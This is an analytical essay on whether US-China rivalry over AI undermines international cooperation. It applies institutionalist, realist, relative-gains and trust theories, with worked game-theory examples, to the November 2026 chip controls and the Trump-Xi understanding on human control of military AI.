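# Does competition over AI undermine international cooperation? Trust, technology sharing, interdependence and institutions

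## What the dispute is about

Countries cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through treaties, informal understandings, joint research and common technical standards, even as some of them compete to lead in the technology. Scholars disagree about how much rivals can cooperate. Some argue that states that distrust each other can still cooperate if they have institutions to work through and economic ties too costly to cut. Others argue that intense competition over AI erodes trust until governments, companies and scientists stop sharing what they know. The debate centers on the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

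The two governments supplied evidence for both views in one week of November 2026. On 16 November the Trump administration issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' access to the best American AI chips, including chips they use remotely in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. Three days later President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep a human involved in any decision to launch a major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as insisting that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

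If Bessent is right, rivalry over chips and agreement about weapons are independent, and the fear that one will spoil the other is overdone. A sceptic could reply that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). An oral promise is easy to make, and on chips, where both countries had a good deal at stake, Washington moved further away from Beijing.

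### What counts as cooperation

Much of the disagreement depends on what "cooperation" means. In *After Hegemony*, a study of how countries manage their economic relations when no single power dominates, Keohane (1984) distinguished cooperation from harmony and discord. Harmony exists when the policies each government would follow anyway, with no thought for the others, already help the others reach their goals, so nobody has to change anything. When those policies do not help and no one tries to adjust, the result is discord, in which governments regard each other's policies as obstacles and hold each other responsible for them. If governments instead adjust their policies in ways that make them more compatible, they cooperate.

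Cooperation between countries does not depend on friendship. Keohane's own example is trade among friendly countries. All of them gain in the aggregate from open markets, but their interests still conflict because some industries lose and press their governments for protection. Protection shifts costs onto other countries, and the governments end up negotiating to contain the dispute. Because cooperation is a reaction to actual or potential conflict, even friendly countries need it, and rivals can achieve it too. Citing studies of crises and game-theoretic experiments, Keohane also observed that threats and punishments combined with promises often secure more cooperation than persuasion and good example alone.

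A harsh chip rule just before a summit does not by itself show that cooperation has failed. The Straits Times noted that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. But it also reported a domestic motive for this rule, as the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

The definition is also stricter than it looks, because it concerns the policies that governments actually follow. If neither army ever meant to let software start a major operation, Trump and Xi stated what their countries already agreed on, which is closer to harmony than to cooperation. If one of the countries gave up or slowed a weapons programme because of the understanding, that is cooperation. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government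 has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

Other writers use "cooperation" more loosely. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, include both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue a common goal in parallel. Their example is a statement of shared intent on AI that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul. In collaboration, parties do something together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. The Shenzhen understanding clearly qualifies as cooperation by this standard. People who count declarations will therefore find much more cooperation on AI than people who count only changed policies.

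### Competition, rivalry and arms races

"Competition" is just as ambiguous. Companies compete for customers, engineers and investment, and their competitors may be domestic or foreign. States are rivals when each cares about its standing relative to the other. The American ban on selling the most advanced chips to China is an example of such rivalry, since its purpose, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), is to keep an advantage. An arms race is a narrower form of rivalry in which each state builds up its military strength because the other is doing so.

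People shift between these meanings, and this has effects. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", along with major policy documents. It distinguishes ordinary talk of an "AI race" or "AI competition" from talk of an "arms race" or a "cold war", which casts the other country as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Scholars call this securitisation. Xi drew a similar line in Washington in September 2026. He saw no need to avoid the word competition, but wanted "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. The contrast is between competition that may improve both sides and competition in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

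Commercial competition makes it harder to measure the effects of rivalry between the United States and China. A laboratory that stops publishing its methods may be hiding them from Beijing or from another laboratory in San Francisco. In the second case, openness is still lost, but the rivalry between the two states didn't cause the loss.

### The claim, link by link

The claim that AI competition undermines cooperation has three steps. First, competition lowers trust, meaning how likely a state thinks it is that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting it. Second, lower trust leads states, companies and scientists to share less research, less safety technology and fewer technical standards. Third, because they share less, they find it harder to agree on new rules and to keep existing ones.

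Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* made an early version of this argument during Trump's first term. It warned that when each country sees every advance by the other as a setback, neither has much reason to coordinate on shared problems or learn from the other's experience. It added that as AI enters weapons, each side may limit transparency to gain an edge. He and Heeks found the same worry among critics of the cold-war narrative, who think it undermines joint research and regulation. These are arguments about what race thinking tends to do, and neither work measured sharing before and after the rhetoric hardened. The Brookings report also described a growing number of papers by joint Chinese and American teams and deep joint investment in AI firms, even though great-power competition was already the organising principle of American foreign policy.

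Each link can fail. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when each side expects it of the other, and also when being exploited would do little harm. Competition over AI could weaken the first two links by changing either condition. It could make Washington think worse of Beijing's intentions. Or it could leave that opinion unchanged but increase the harm from misjudging those intentions, so that a degree of trust that used to be enough for cooperation no longer is.

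Sharing can also fall for reasons other than distrust. Bucknall and colleagues list several risks that hold rivals back from joint safety research, including the chance that the work could help the other side catch up. A leading country with that worry will keep its results to itself even if it is certain that its partner will honour every promise. This matters in practice because hotlines and scientific exchanges may repair trust, but they don't give a country that wants to stay ahead a reason to share.

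The last link, from sharing to rules, looks the least secure, because how much a fall in sharing damages common rules probably depends on the kind of rule. A promise to keep a human in a military decision requires no exchange of code or research. But if a rule depends on inspection, both sides have to accept the method of checking. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits during the Cold War, and Bucknall and colleagues credit that work with helping to advance arms control.

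### The liberal reply and the realist doubt

Liberals dispute the chain of reasoning at two points. Their first argument is interdependence, meaning that each side relies on the other and breaking the tie would harm both, though not always equally. Emmie Hine's *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that China mines roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare earth minerals and processes 90 per cent of them, while the American company Nvidia has 92 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. In 2025 Washington agreed to permit a restricted Nvidia chip again, and in exchange Beijing loosened its limits on rare earths. The deal shows that a break would harm both sides, but it also shows each side using the other's dependence as leverage, which is less peaceful than the effect liberals have in mind.

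Concern for relations with Beijing may also have held competition back in one case. When critics asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, ABC News reported. This is weak evidence, because Trump was guessing at the motives of a subordinate who was in trouble.

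The second argument concerns institutions. An institution, or regime, is a lasting set of rules, norms and procedures for an issue, with or without a formal organisation behind it. It establishes what governments can expect of each other and makes each promise part of a series, so that breaking one has consequences for the next. This is supposed to make promises credible between states that have no particular reason to believe each other.

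Liberal institutionalists, whose theory is built on these ideas, assume that governments are self-interested. They argue that institutions can lead even selfish governments to cooperate without a world government to force them. Keohane added that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. The economic regimes he studied took shape under American leadership after the Second World War, and he argued that they could outlast it. He thought that states could also create regimes without a dominant power if they shared sufficiently important interests, but not that they would find it easy. This is a difficulty for AI, because there is little in the way of an AI regime between the United States and China to maintain. Much of Keohane's discussion also concerns the United States, Europe and Japan, which were military allies, unlike the United States and China.

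Realism is a family of theories in which insecurity and concern for relative power limit how far states cooperate, because there is no government above them. A state that arms or innovates to protect itself tends to make its neighbours less safe, even if it does not intend to. This is the security dilemma of Jervis's title, and it makes common interests hard to realise. Some realists go further and treat rivalry between a rising power and an established one as inevitable. The best-known version is the political scientist Graham Allison's "Thucydides trap", a historical argument that such pairs are likely to go to war, though He and Heeks cite scholars who find flaws in how he chose his cases. Realists can explain the Shenzhen understanding, because states can safely agree on matters that do not affect the balance of power. Liberals may see it as the first piece of an institution, and one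 meeting is not enough to show which view is right.

### Governments, companies and scientists

Scientists, companies and governments all cooperate on AI, and cooperation can fall at one of these levels while it holds at another. Bucknall and colleagues found it strongest among scientists, followed by companies and then governments. Chinese and American researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. On AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Among companies, Microsoft founded a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made much deeper neural networks practical. AI did not reach the agenda of a summit between the American and Chinese governments until 2023.

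The motives also differ. A scientist wants a colleague's expertise, and a company wants a supplier or a product that works in a foreign market. Neither needs to care about the balance of power. The usual pattern was partly reversed in November 2026, when the two presidents agreed on something while an American rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips.

However, the levels can affect one another. Guidance for academics may include checking foreign partners against sanctions lists and the American list of export-controlled goods, and a government committee reviews foreign investments that could affect national security. Rivalry between states can therefore reduce contact between two laboratories even when their members trust each other as much as before.

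### Why AI is a hard case

Like nuclear power, AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. But He and Heeks record two differences that matter when writing rules. AI has spread through industry and daily life, with future uses that are still unclear, and digital technology is harder to confine to one territory than a missile system. A government that wants to withhold military AI from a rival cannot cleanly separate it from civilian AI, and may withhold a lot of civilian research too.

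Private companies do most AI development. A president can make promises on behalf of his army, but the models and the techniques for making them safe belong largely to firms with competitors and shareholders, so an agreement to share them needs consent from people who are not part of the negotiations. The speed of the technology makes this problem worse. Years before the Shenzhen meeting, Brookings was worried that military capabilities would advance faster than the procedures for keeping humans involved in decisions.

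AI is also difficult to observe. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory, which works for things that are visible from the air. Aerial photographs cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. Even the physical side of AI is hard to track. According to ABC News, the November chip rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. The requirement would be unnecessary if American officials could already see who was using American chips. When a state cannot check what its rival is doing, its decision to cooperate depends heavily on what it expects the rival to do, and a race is said to worsen those expectations.

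## How institutions help rivals cooperate, and the relative-gains objection

A government that distrusts its rival may still keep an agreement with it if it would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Liberal institutionalists base most of their case on this point. For it to hold, both governments must expect to deal with each other again, and each must discover the other's cheating soon enough to respond. Keohane set out the argument in 1985 with Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran computer tournaments to see which strategies did well in repeated games. Game theory specifies the conditions without which the argument fails, and AI makes several of them harder to meet.

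### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the game Jervis used, a player earns T by cheating a partner who cooperates, R if both cooperate, and P if both cheat. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A player who cooperates while the other cheats earns the least. If the two meet only once, both cheat and earn P when they could have had R.

When the game is repeated, players can sustain cooperation because either can answer cheating today with cheating tomorrow. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, which two rival states can leave alone because each knows that if it shot down one of the other's, the other would do the same. In the trenches of the First World War, small opposing units kept a tacit truce against their commanders' orders.

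How much the players must care about the future depends on the punishment they expect. The simplest is a "grim trigger", under which each player cooperates until the other cheats and then cheats for ever. Call δ the weight a player puts on the next round, a number between 0 and 1, so that 10 points in the next round are worth 10δ points now. Call n the number of rounds a cheat enjoys before the other side detects the cheating and punishes it. A loyal player earns R in every round, while a cheat earns T for n rounds and P in every round after that. Adding up the rounds with their weights, loyalty is worth R/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth [T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ]/(1 − δ). Loyalty is worth at least as much as cheating when

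δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is the extra that a cheat earns per round before the punishment. The bottom is how far its earnings fall once the punishment starts. With R at 5 and P at 1, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Prize for cheating (T) | Rounds before punishment (n) | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.79 |
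| 9 | 6 | 0.89 |

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed not to build some class of military AI system. T is then the value of building it in secret while the other side holds back. Raising T from 7 to 9 raises the weight each side must put on the next round from a third to a half, which is still not very demanding. Slow detection raises the required weight more. If T is 9 and cheating goes unpunished for three rounds, it rises to 0.79. If a round lasts six months, those three rounds give the cheater a head start of a year and a half.

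A violation of an AI agreement could well stay hidden for that long, since software leaves so little for outsiders to see. The lag also continues after discovery, until somebody acts. The Commerce Department's slow response to suspected chip diversion through Singapore suggests that officials can suspect a violation for some time without doing much about it. An agreement can survive a longer lag if the players are more patient. If T is 9, players with a δ of 0.9 can tolerate six rounds of delay, but players with a δ of 0.6 only one.

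The weight δ that a player puts on the next round depends on both its patience and how likely it thinks that round is. Believing that a single lead in AI could be final therefore lowers δ. If two perfectly patient governments both see a one-in-four chance in every round that somebody gains an irreversible lead, δ can be no higher than 0.75. That is enough to sustain cooperation if each can punish cheating after one round, but not if punishment takes three. The belief also makes cooperation harder by raising T, because the cheat might be the one who gains the lead.

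P works in the other direction. If both governments think an unrestrained race could end in disaster for both, P might fall from 1 to −3, which lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 with T at 9 and n at 1. A government that expects to do well out of an open race has a high P, and a P of 4 raises the threshold to 0.8. So the same two countries can be easy or hard to hold to an agreement depending on how much they fear the race itself, whatever they think of each other.

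The condition shows when cooperation can last but does not predict that it will. Two players who always cheat are also in equilibrium, since neither can gain by being the only one to stop. The formula also omits the payoff to a player who cooperates while the other cheats, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to go first. The risk of being cheated is the central difficulty in assurance games, in which both sides want to cooperate but neither is sure the other will.

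### What institutions change

Axelrod and Keohane listed the features of a relationship that make the future matter: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when they change course. Long horizons and regular stakes raise δ, while good information and quick feedback lower n. On this account, an institution is useful to the extent that it raises δ or lowers n.

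Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, had already asked why states would want institutions, given that conflict may be the normal condition of world politics. His answer draws on the economics of market failure. Buyers and sellers sometimes miss a trade that would benefit both because each knows too little about the other or because haggling costs too much. He argues that governments miss agreements for the same reasons, and create regimes to miss fewer of them. *After Hegemony* developed the idea into a list of the functions regimes serve.

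Information is the most important thing institutions provide for cooperation on AI. A regime can require its members to report what they do and let others check the reports, which shortens n. It also defines cheating, which matters when a promise is ambiguous. If two armies promise to keep a human involved in military decisions, an officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in some sense. Without a shared definition, one army could regard this practice as compliance while the other treated it as a breach and retaliated. Under a grim trigger, one such misunderstanding ends cooperation permanently.

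Reputation adds to the punishment for cheating, because a government that breaks its word to one partner may make other partners warier too. A regime makes the broken promise easier for them to recognise. In the condition, the cheat's earnings after detection then fall below P. But violations that nobody discovers don't damage a government's reputation, and a government with a poor record on trade can be quite reliable on arms, so the penalty may not spread as far as the theory predicts.

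Institutions can lower transaction costs, which are the time, staff and political effort needed to make an agreement. Negotiators who meet in a standing forum with settled procedures do not have to argue each time about who attends and what the words mean. This could matter more for AI than for most subjects, because a rule that names a particular kind of model or chip may be out of date in a few years and need amending. Governments that must start from nothing at each amendment will probably let the rule lapse.

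Linking two issues can sustain an agreement that would fail on its own. Suppose two governments have a δ of 0.45, and on every issue each gets 5 from mutual cooperation (R) and 1 from mutual cheating (P). An AI agreement with a payoff of 9 for cheating fails because it requires a δ of at least 0.5. A trade agreement with a payoff of 7 for cheating succeeds because it requires only 0.33. If the governments treat a breach of either agreement as a breach of both, a cheat does best by breaking both at once. The combined payoffs are then 16 for cheating, 10 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual cheating, which gives a threshold of 0.43. Both agreements now hold, because the trade agreement's threshold is low enough to bring the combined threshold below 0.45. Fearon notes that, in Keohane's account, linkage also lets a government that loses on one issue be compensated on another.

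Linkage can also make a sound agreement fail along with a weak one. Bessent insisted that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition, which amounts to refusing to link the two. This protects the military promise from the dispute over chips, but it also means that access to chips cannot be used as a reward for keeping the promise.

### Whether institutions have any force of their own

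*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) argues, against liberals, that institutions reflect the distribution of power and do little to change what states do, because powerful states write the rules and follow them while the rules suit them. In Mearsheimer's view, the balance between the two superpowers kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and NATO was the form that the American side of that balance took. He also criticized liberal institutionalists for concentrating on cheating, mostly in economic and environmental affairs, and neglecting states' worry about who gains more.

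Mearsheimer blamed an ideological dislike of realism for American policymakers' continued expansion of institutions that, in his view, made little difference. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, doubted this explanation because realist thinking dominated policy debate. As in Keohane's earlier work, they assumed that states are self-interested and cooperate only where they have significant common interests. Such states would not spend money and political effort on institutions unless they expected some return. Their theory therefore predicts that states create institutions out of self-interest, as Mearsheimer stressed, because institutions can affect how other states behave.

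This reply answers the charge of naivety well, but it is weaker evidence that institutions have an effect. Governments may expect an effect and be wrong, or they may value an institution as a display for voters. Ruggie (1995) answered Mearsheimer by pointing out that American policymakers after the Second World War had institutional aims in supporting the United Nations, founding NATO and encouraging European unification, and that realists opposed them at every turn. Because Americans disagreed about whether to build these institutions, it is harder to describe them as simply a reflection of American power. This history does not show that the institutions later made any state do something it would otherwise have avoided.

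The clearest evidence would come from an institution that still shaped states' behavior after the distribution of power had changed. Keohane claimed that economic regimes could outlast American dominance, but AI offers no comparable test yet. A good record of compliance would not settle the matter either. Fearon cites an argument by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom that states choose how deep their agreements go, and agree only to what they expect they can enforce. If they are right, compliance is high partly because states avoid promises they would be tempted to break.

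Fearon argues that monitoring problems affect bargaining before any deal is reached. When governments think they cannot monitor a deal, he expects them to discuss how to monitor it, make vague commitments that serve some other political purpose, or not bargain at all. The unwritten Shenzhen understanding looks like one of these vague commitments. It may still be a useful start, since Fearon allows that governments sometimes use such agreements to organise later talks. Mearsheimer could fairly add that neither side has had to give anything up for it yet.

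### How a long future can delay agreement

Almost all the arguments so far imply that cooperation is easier when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon argues that this is only half true, because the repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out the hard part, which is agreeing on terms. It assumes a single cooperative arrangement that the players either keep or break. Real governments must first choose among many possible arrangements, and they disagree about which is best. The longer they expect an arrangement to last, the more reason they have to bargain hard over its terms.

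His model has two states and two possible deals. Each deal divides a benefit of 1 per unit of time. State 1 receives x under the deal it prefers and the smaller amount y under the other, and state 2 receives the remainder. While the states hold out, they pay the costs of having no agreement, c₁ and c₂. Both discount the future at a rate r, and a low r means a long shadow of the future. The first to give way gets its worse deal. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay is

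(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Suppose that x is 1 and y is 0, that lack of agreement costs each state 5 a year, and that both discount at 10 per cent a year. The expected delay is one year, and Fearon calculates that the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discount at only 5 per cent, the expected delay doubles. If they discount at 10 per cent but lack of agreement costs each only 1 a year, the expected delay is five years. Patient states wait longer because they give more weight to the future benefits of the better deal, and another year without agreement matters little by comparison. States also wait longer when lack of agreement costs them less.

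Fearon applies this to the early Cold War. Standard cooperation theory does not easily explain the arms race of the 1950s, because the race was expensive and both superpowers expected to face each other for decades. Verification was one obstacle to an agreement, since Moscow refused inspections on its territory. But the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that Washington should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Although he considered the race expensive, he wanted to wait because he expected the Soviets to tire first.

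Both AI powers can reason this way. An American official who thinks that chip controls will widen the American lead has a reason to postpone any deal that would fix the present balance, and so does a Chinese official who thinks that domestic chips will soon close the gap. At least one of them must be wrong, but each can still act on the belief and delay. Trust has little to do with this, since each could be certain that the other would honour an agreement and still prefer to sign it later, on better terms.

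Fearon points out that his model has limits. It allows only two deals, whereas governments can usually compromise between two proposals. Standard models predict immediate agreement when bargainers know each other's positions and can make any offer, but theory allows both quick settlements and long standoffs when they are unsure of each other's positions. His historical comparisons are also broad. Border disputes, which concern very durable settlements, do tend to drag on, while central banks arrange short currency interventions quickly. But these cases differ in many other ways.

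Even so, Fearon suggests that regimes deserve more attention as places to bargain. Past agreements give negotiators an obvious place to settle, and rules can specify who makes offers and in what order. A regime also makes failure more politically damaging, because a breakdown threatens more than the item under discussion. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. But deadlines do not reliably produce agreement. Two rounds later, the United States and the European Community let a similar deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies.

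In a group negotiation, a state that holds out also risks exclusion. When France and Germany bargained with Britain over the Single European Act, they put pressure on it by raising the prospect of a free trade area that excluded Britain. Neither the United States nor China faces much of that risk in a negotiation about limits on the most advanced AI, because an agreement that left out either country would miss much of what it was meant to control.

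The fairness of a deal also affects enforcement. In Fearon's model, the state with the worse side of a deal has more reason to break it. If T is 9, P is 1 and n is 1 in the earlier condition, an even deal that gives each state 5 needs a δ of 0.5. If one state gets 6.5 and the other 3.5, the disadvantaged state needs a δ of about 0.69. A government that wins much better terms than its rival may therefore get a less reliable promise in return.

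### The relative-gains objection

Realists have a deeper objection, which would apply even if nobody cheated and the terms were already on the table. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that liberal institutionalists had accepted the realist premise of anarchy (the lack of a government above states) and misunderstood what follows from it. Under anarchy today's partner can become tomorrow's enemy, and nobody will come to the rescue. States therefore care about how a deal changes their position relative to the partner. Grieco called them "defensive positionalists". They want to prevent others from gaining on them, and do not necessarily want to maximise their own lead. He wrote a state's utility as

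U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap. Let V be 3 and W be 5. A state that looks only at its own gain has a k of 0, values the deal at 3 and accepts. At a k of 1 the deal is worth 1 and the state still accepts. Once k exceeds 1.5 the value is negative, and the state turns down a deal that would have made it richer, from a partner it fully expects to keep its word.

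A state that would refuse an unbalanced deal may accept a rebalanced one. If the partner hands over 1, each side gains 4, the gap disappears and the deal is worth 4 at any value of k. Positional states will therefore look for balanced deals, and information about who is gaining helps them find one. Keohane and Martin argued that institutions have a larger role when states worry about the distribution of gains, because institutions can show members how the gains are divided and help even them out over time. With AI, the difficulty is what form the compensation would take. If Washington feared that a joint project would help Beijing catch up, Beijing could compensate it with rare earths or market access, but neither would undo the advance in Chinese AI. Washington would have to judge how much of either would make up for losing a year of its lead.

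In 1991 two political scientists, Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell, published formal models that narrowed the objection. Snidal added more states. Between two states, any gap in the partner's favour is a loss of position, but when there are several, a state that gains less than its partner still gains relative to everyone outside the deal. In a simplified version of the example, the partner gains 5, the state gains 3, and two other countries gain nothing. The other three countries gain about 1.67 on average, so the state has improved its position against that average, and a high k (strong concern about relative gains) now makes the deal more attractive. If the state refuses and its rivals deal with each other, it falls behind.

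In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange about these models (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco complains that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. His complaint has some merit even if one accepts the model. Averaging assumes that governments worry equally about all other countries, which they do not. An American official is unlikely to find a Chinese advance in AI more acceptable because the United States has moved further ahead of Brazil. Snidal's reply is weakest when two countries are far ahead of the rest and preoccupied with each other, as the United States and China roughly are.

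Powell's reply explains where k comes from. In his model, states care only about their own welfare, not about being ahead for its own sake, and relative gains matter when a state could use an advantage to attack its partner. If war would do little enough damage for force to be a realistic option, an unequal deal is dangerous and cooperation can become impossible. If war would be too damaging to be worthwhile, the stronger state cannot do much with its advantage and the weaker one can accept the deal. The same governments, with the same aims, may therefore worry little about relative gains in one period and a great deal in another. Grieco considered this model constructive but thought it left out other sources of sensitivity, and some are easy to think of. A state might fear economic pressure, for example, or the loss of allies to a more successful rival.

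Fearon builds on Powell's work and treats relative gains as a problem of credible commitment. The stronger state cannot convincingly promise to leave its future advantage unused. This problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that retaliation may not solve it, because the first exchange can weaken the state that would have to retaliate in the second. The earlier condition can take account of this. Let q be the chance that by the time punishment is due, the cheat's lead has made it immune, so that it keeps earning T for ever. Cooperation then requires

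δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − q)(T − P)]

With T at 9, R at 5, P at 1 and n at 1, a q of 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.71. When q reaches 0.5, the threshold is 1 and no amount of patience is enough. Even an institution that detected every violation after one round would not save the agreement, because detection helps only while the injured state can still respond. This is the most serious theoretical difficulty that AI poses for the liberal argument, but its severity depends entirely on q, which nobody has measured.

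There is less empirical evidence for the relative-gains theory than its prominence in the debate suggests. Fearon reviewed Grieco's study of talks between the United States and the European Community on non-tariff trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno's study of American responses to Japanese industrial policy. Governments in both bargained hard for advantage, but he found little sign that they feared military threats or economic extortion. A country may bargain for a larger share simply because it wants its high-technology firms to earn more in the long run. Fearon's standard is also useful for chip controls. Washington's stated aim of keeping an advantage over China is, on its own, as consistent with commercial ambition as with the relative-gains theory.

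### What would make k high or low for AI

Grieco expected k to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the subject is security, when the state's own power is declining, and when gains are easy to turn into capabilities or influence elsewhere. Most of these conditions suggest a high k for the United States and China on AI. Because AI is dual-use, a partner may be able to turn a commercial gain into a military one without breaking any promise. It is harder to establish whether either country sees itself as declining, and opinion within each government may well be divided.

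A high k does not rule out every agreement, because k multiplies the gap between the two sides' gains. If a hotline would help both sides equally, W − V is zero and even an extremely sensitive state can accept it. A shared promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions may be similar, if neither army depends more on automation than the other. Access to advanced chips is different, because the buyer gains computing power while the seller gains only money. Two governments could therefore consistently agree about weapons and fight over chips in the same week, as happened in November 2026.

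The leader and the follower also see the gap differently. When they exchange research on equal terms, the follower usually has more to learn, so it can favour openness while giving up little. If the lead changed hands, the two sides would probably swap arguments.

By Powell's reasoning, nuclear weapons should keep k low, because a war between the two countries would be ruinous whichever had the better models. This holds as long as AI does not let one country get around the other's deterrent, for example by finding its hidden missile submarines or disabling the systems its president would use to order a response. An official who finds this plausible has a reason to treat a modest lead as dangerous. The possibility of coercion short of war would also raise k, because a state with better AI might use it for cyberattacks, believing that its opponent would not start a nuclear war over them.

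Whether a state can accept a rival gaining more from an exchange also depends on how long the rival's lead would last. Competitors can catch up by hiring away engineers, reconstructing methods and learning from models that others have released. If this takes only months, the gap from any one exchange is temporary, and a state can accept it. But if AI speeds up the development of better AI, a small gap may grow until the state that is behind cannot respond. Two officials with identical views about China could therefore disagree about an exchange because one expects the gap to close and the other expects it to grow.

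Outsiders cannot observe k directly, but they can watch how a government responds to better terms. A state that is bargaining for advantage should accept when the other side offers it a larger share of any kind. A state that fears for its future position should insist on terms that preserve the balance of capability, and reject money or market access that leaves it weaker. If a state refuses even balanced terms, the likely obstacle is cheating, domestic politics or the lack of any common interest, and adjusting the shares will not remove it.

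## How an AI race lowers trust

Two governments can want the same agreement and find its terms fair, yet fail to reach it because neither is sure what the other wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of cooperation on this uncertainty in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Kydd uses "trust" to mean a belief that the other side is willing to reciprocate cooperation, as E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* explains. A government can therefore trust a country it dislikes, and that trust can be mistaken.

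Slantchev (2006), reviewing Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, pointed out that analyses of cooperation usually put states in a prisoner's dilemma. Kydd instead included both peaceful and exploitative states, and assumed that states cannot be sure which kind they are facing. Two peaceful states are in an assurance game, and either will race if it is too worried that the other will.

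### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to race to develop a dangerous AI system or hold back. Each gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while the other holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, the expected value of holding back is 4p and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good as racing only if p is at least two-thirds.

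The threshold rises if the system matters more, so that a state left without it would be at its rival's mercy. If holding back alone is worth −4, for example, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent. A state that puts p at 75 per cent would have held back when the penalty was mild, but now it races, even though its opinion of the rival hasn't changed. Higher stakes can therefore prevent cooperation even when both states still like mutual restraint best.

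In the letters of the repeated game, with S for the payoff to holding back alone, the threshold is

(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

R is now larger than T, which is what separates an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. With R at 4 and T at 3, the formula gives:

| Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Lowest p at which a state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 2 | −4 | 86% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
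| −2 | −4 | 67% |

Higher stakes do not always make cooperation harder. As in the repeated game, the threshold falls if the race itself becomes more dangerous. An official who mainly fears Chinese dominance and one who mainly fears losing control of AI may both call the stakes enormous but disagree about whether to hold back.

A state also has to consider whether its rival trusts it. Suppose Washington sees an 80 per cent chance that Beijing prefers mutual restraint and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance that it trusts Washington enough to act on that preference. The chance that Beijing holds back, p, is then only 64 per cent, and Washington races even though it thinks Beijing probably prefers restraint. Reassuring a rival about one's own intentions can therefore matter as much as learning about the rival's.

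Racing can lower trust as well as raise the amount of trust required. Suppose that exploitative states always race, while peaceful states race half the time, out of fear. A government that thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to be peaceful should lower that estimate to 67 per cent if it sees the rival race. But if the stakes are so high that every state races whatever it prefers, racing is no evidence of intentions and the estimate should stay at 80 per cent. Trust cannot recover either, because no state shows good intentions by holding back. Similarly, when companies hurry for profit, their speed is poor evidence of what their government wants.

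Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a coordinated attack, or an unintended output for a strategic signal. A government that already distrusts its rival is more likely to make this mistake, and each mistake gives it another apparent reason for distrust.

### Signals that can rebuild trust

A promise alone does little to restore trust. In the game above, a state that plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races too, so it has a reason to promise restraint. A state that means to hold back would make the same promise, so the rival cannot tell which kind of state it faces. The oral understanding at Shenzhen has this weakness, whatever the two presidents intended.

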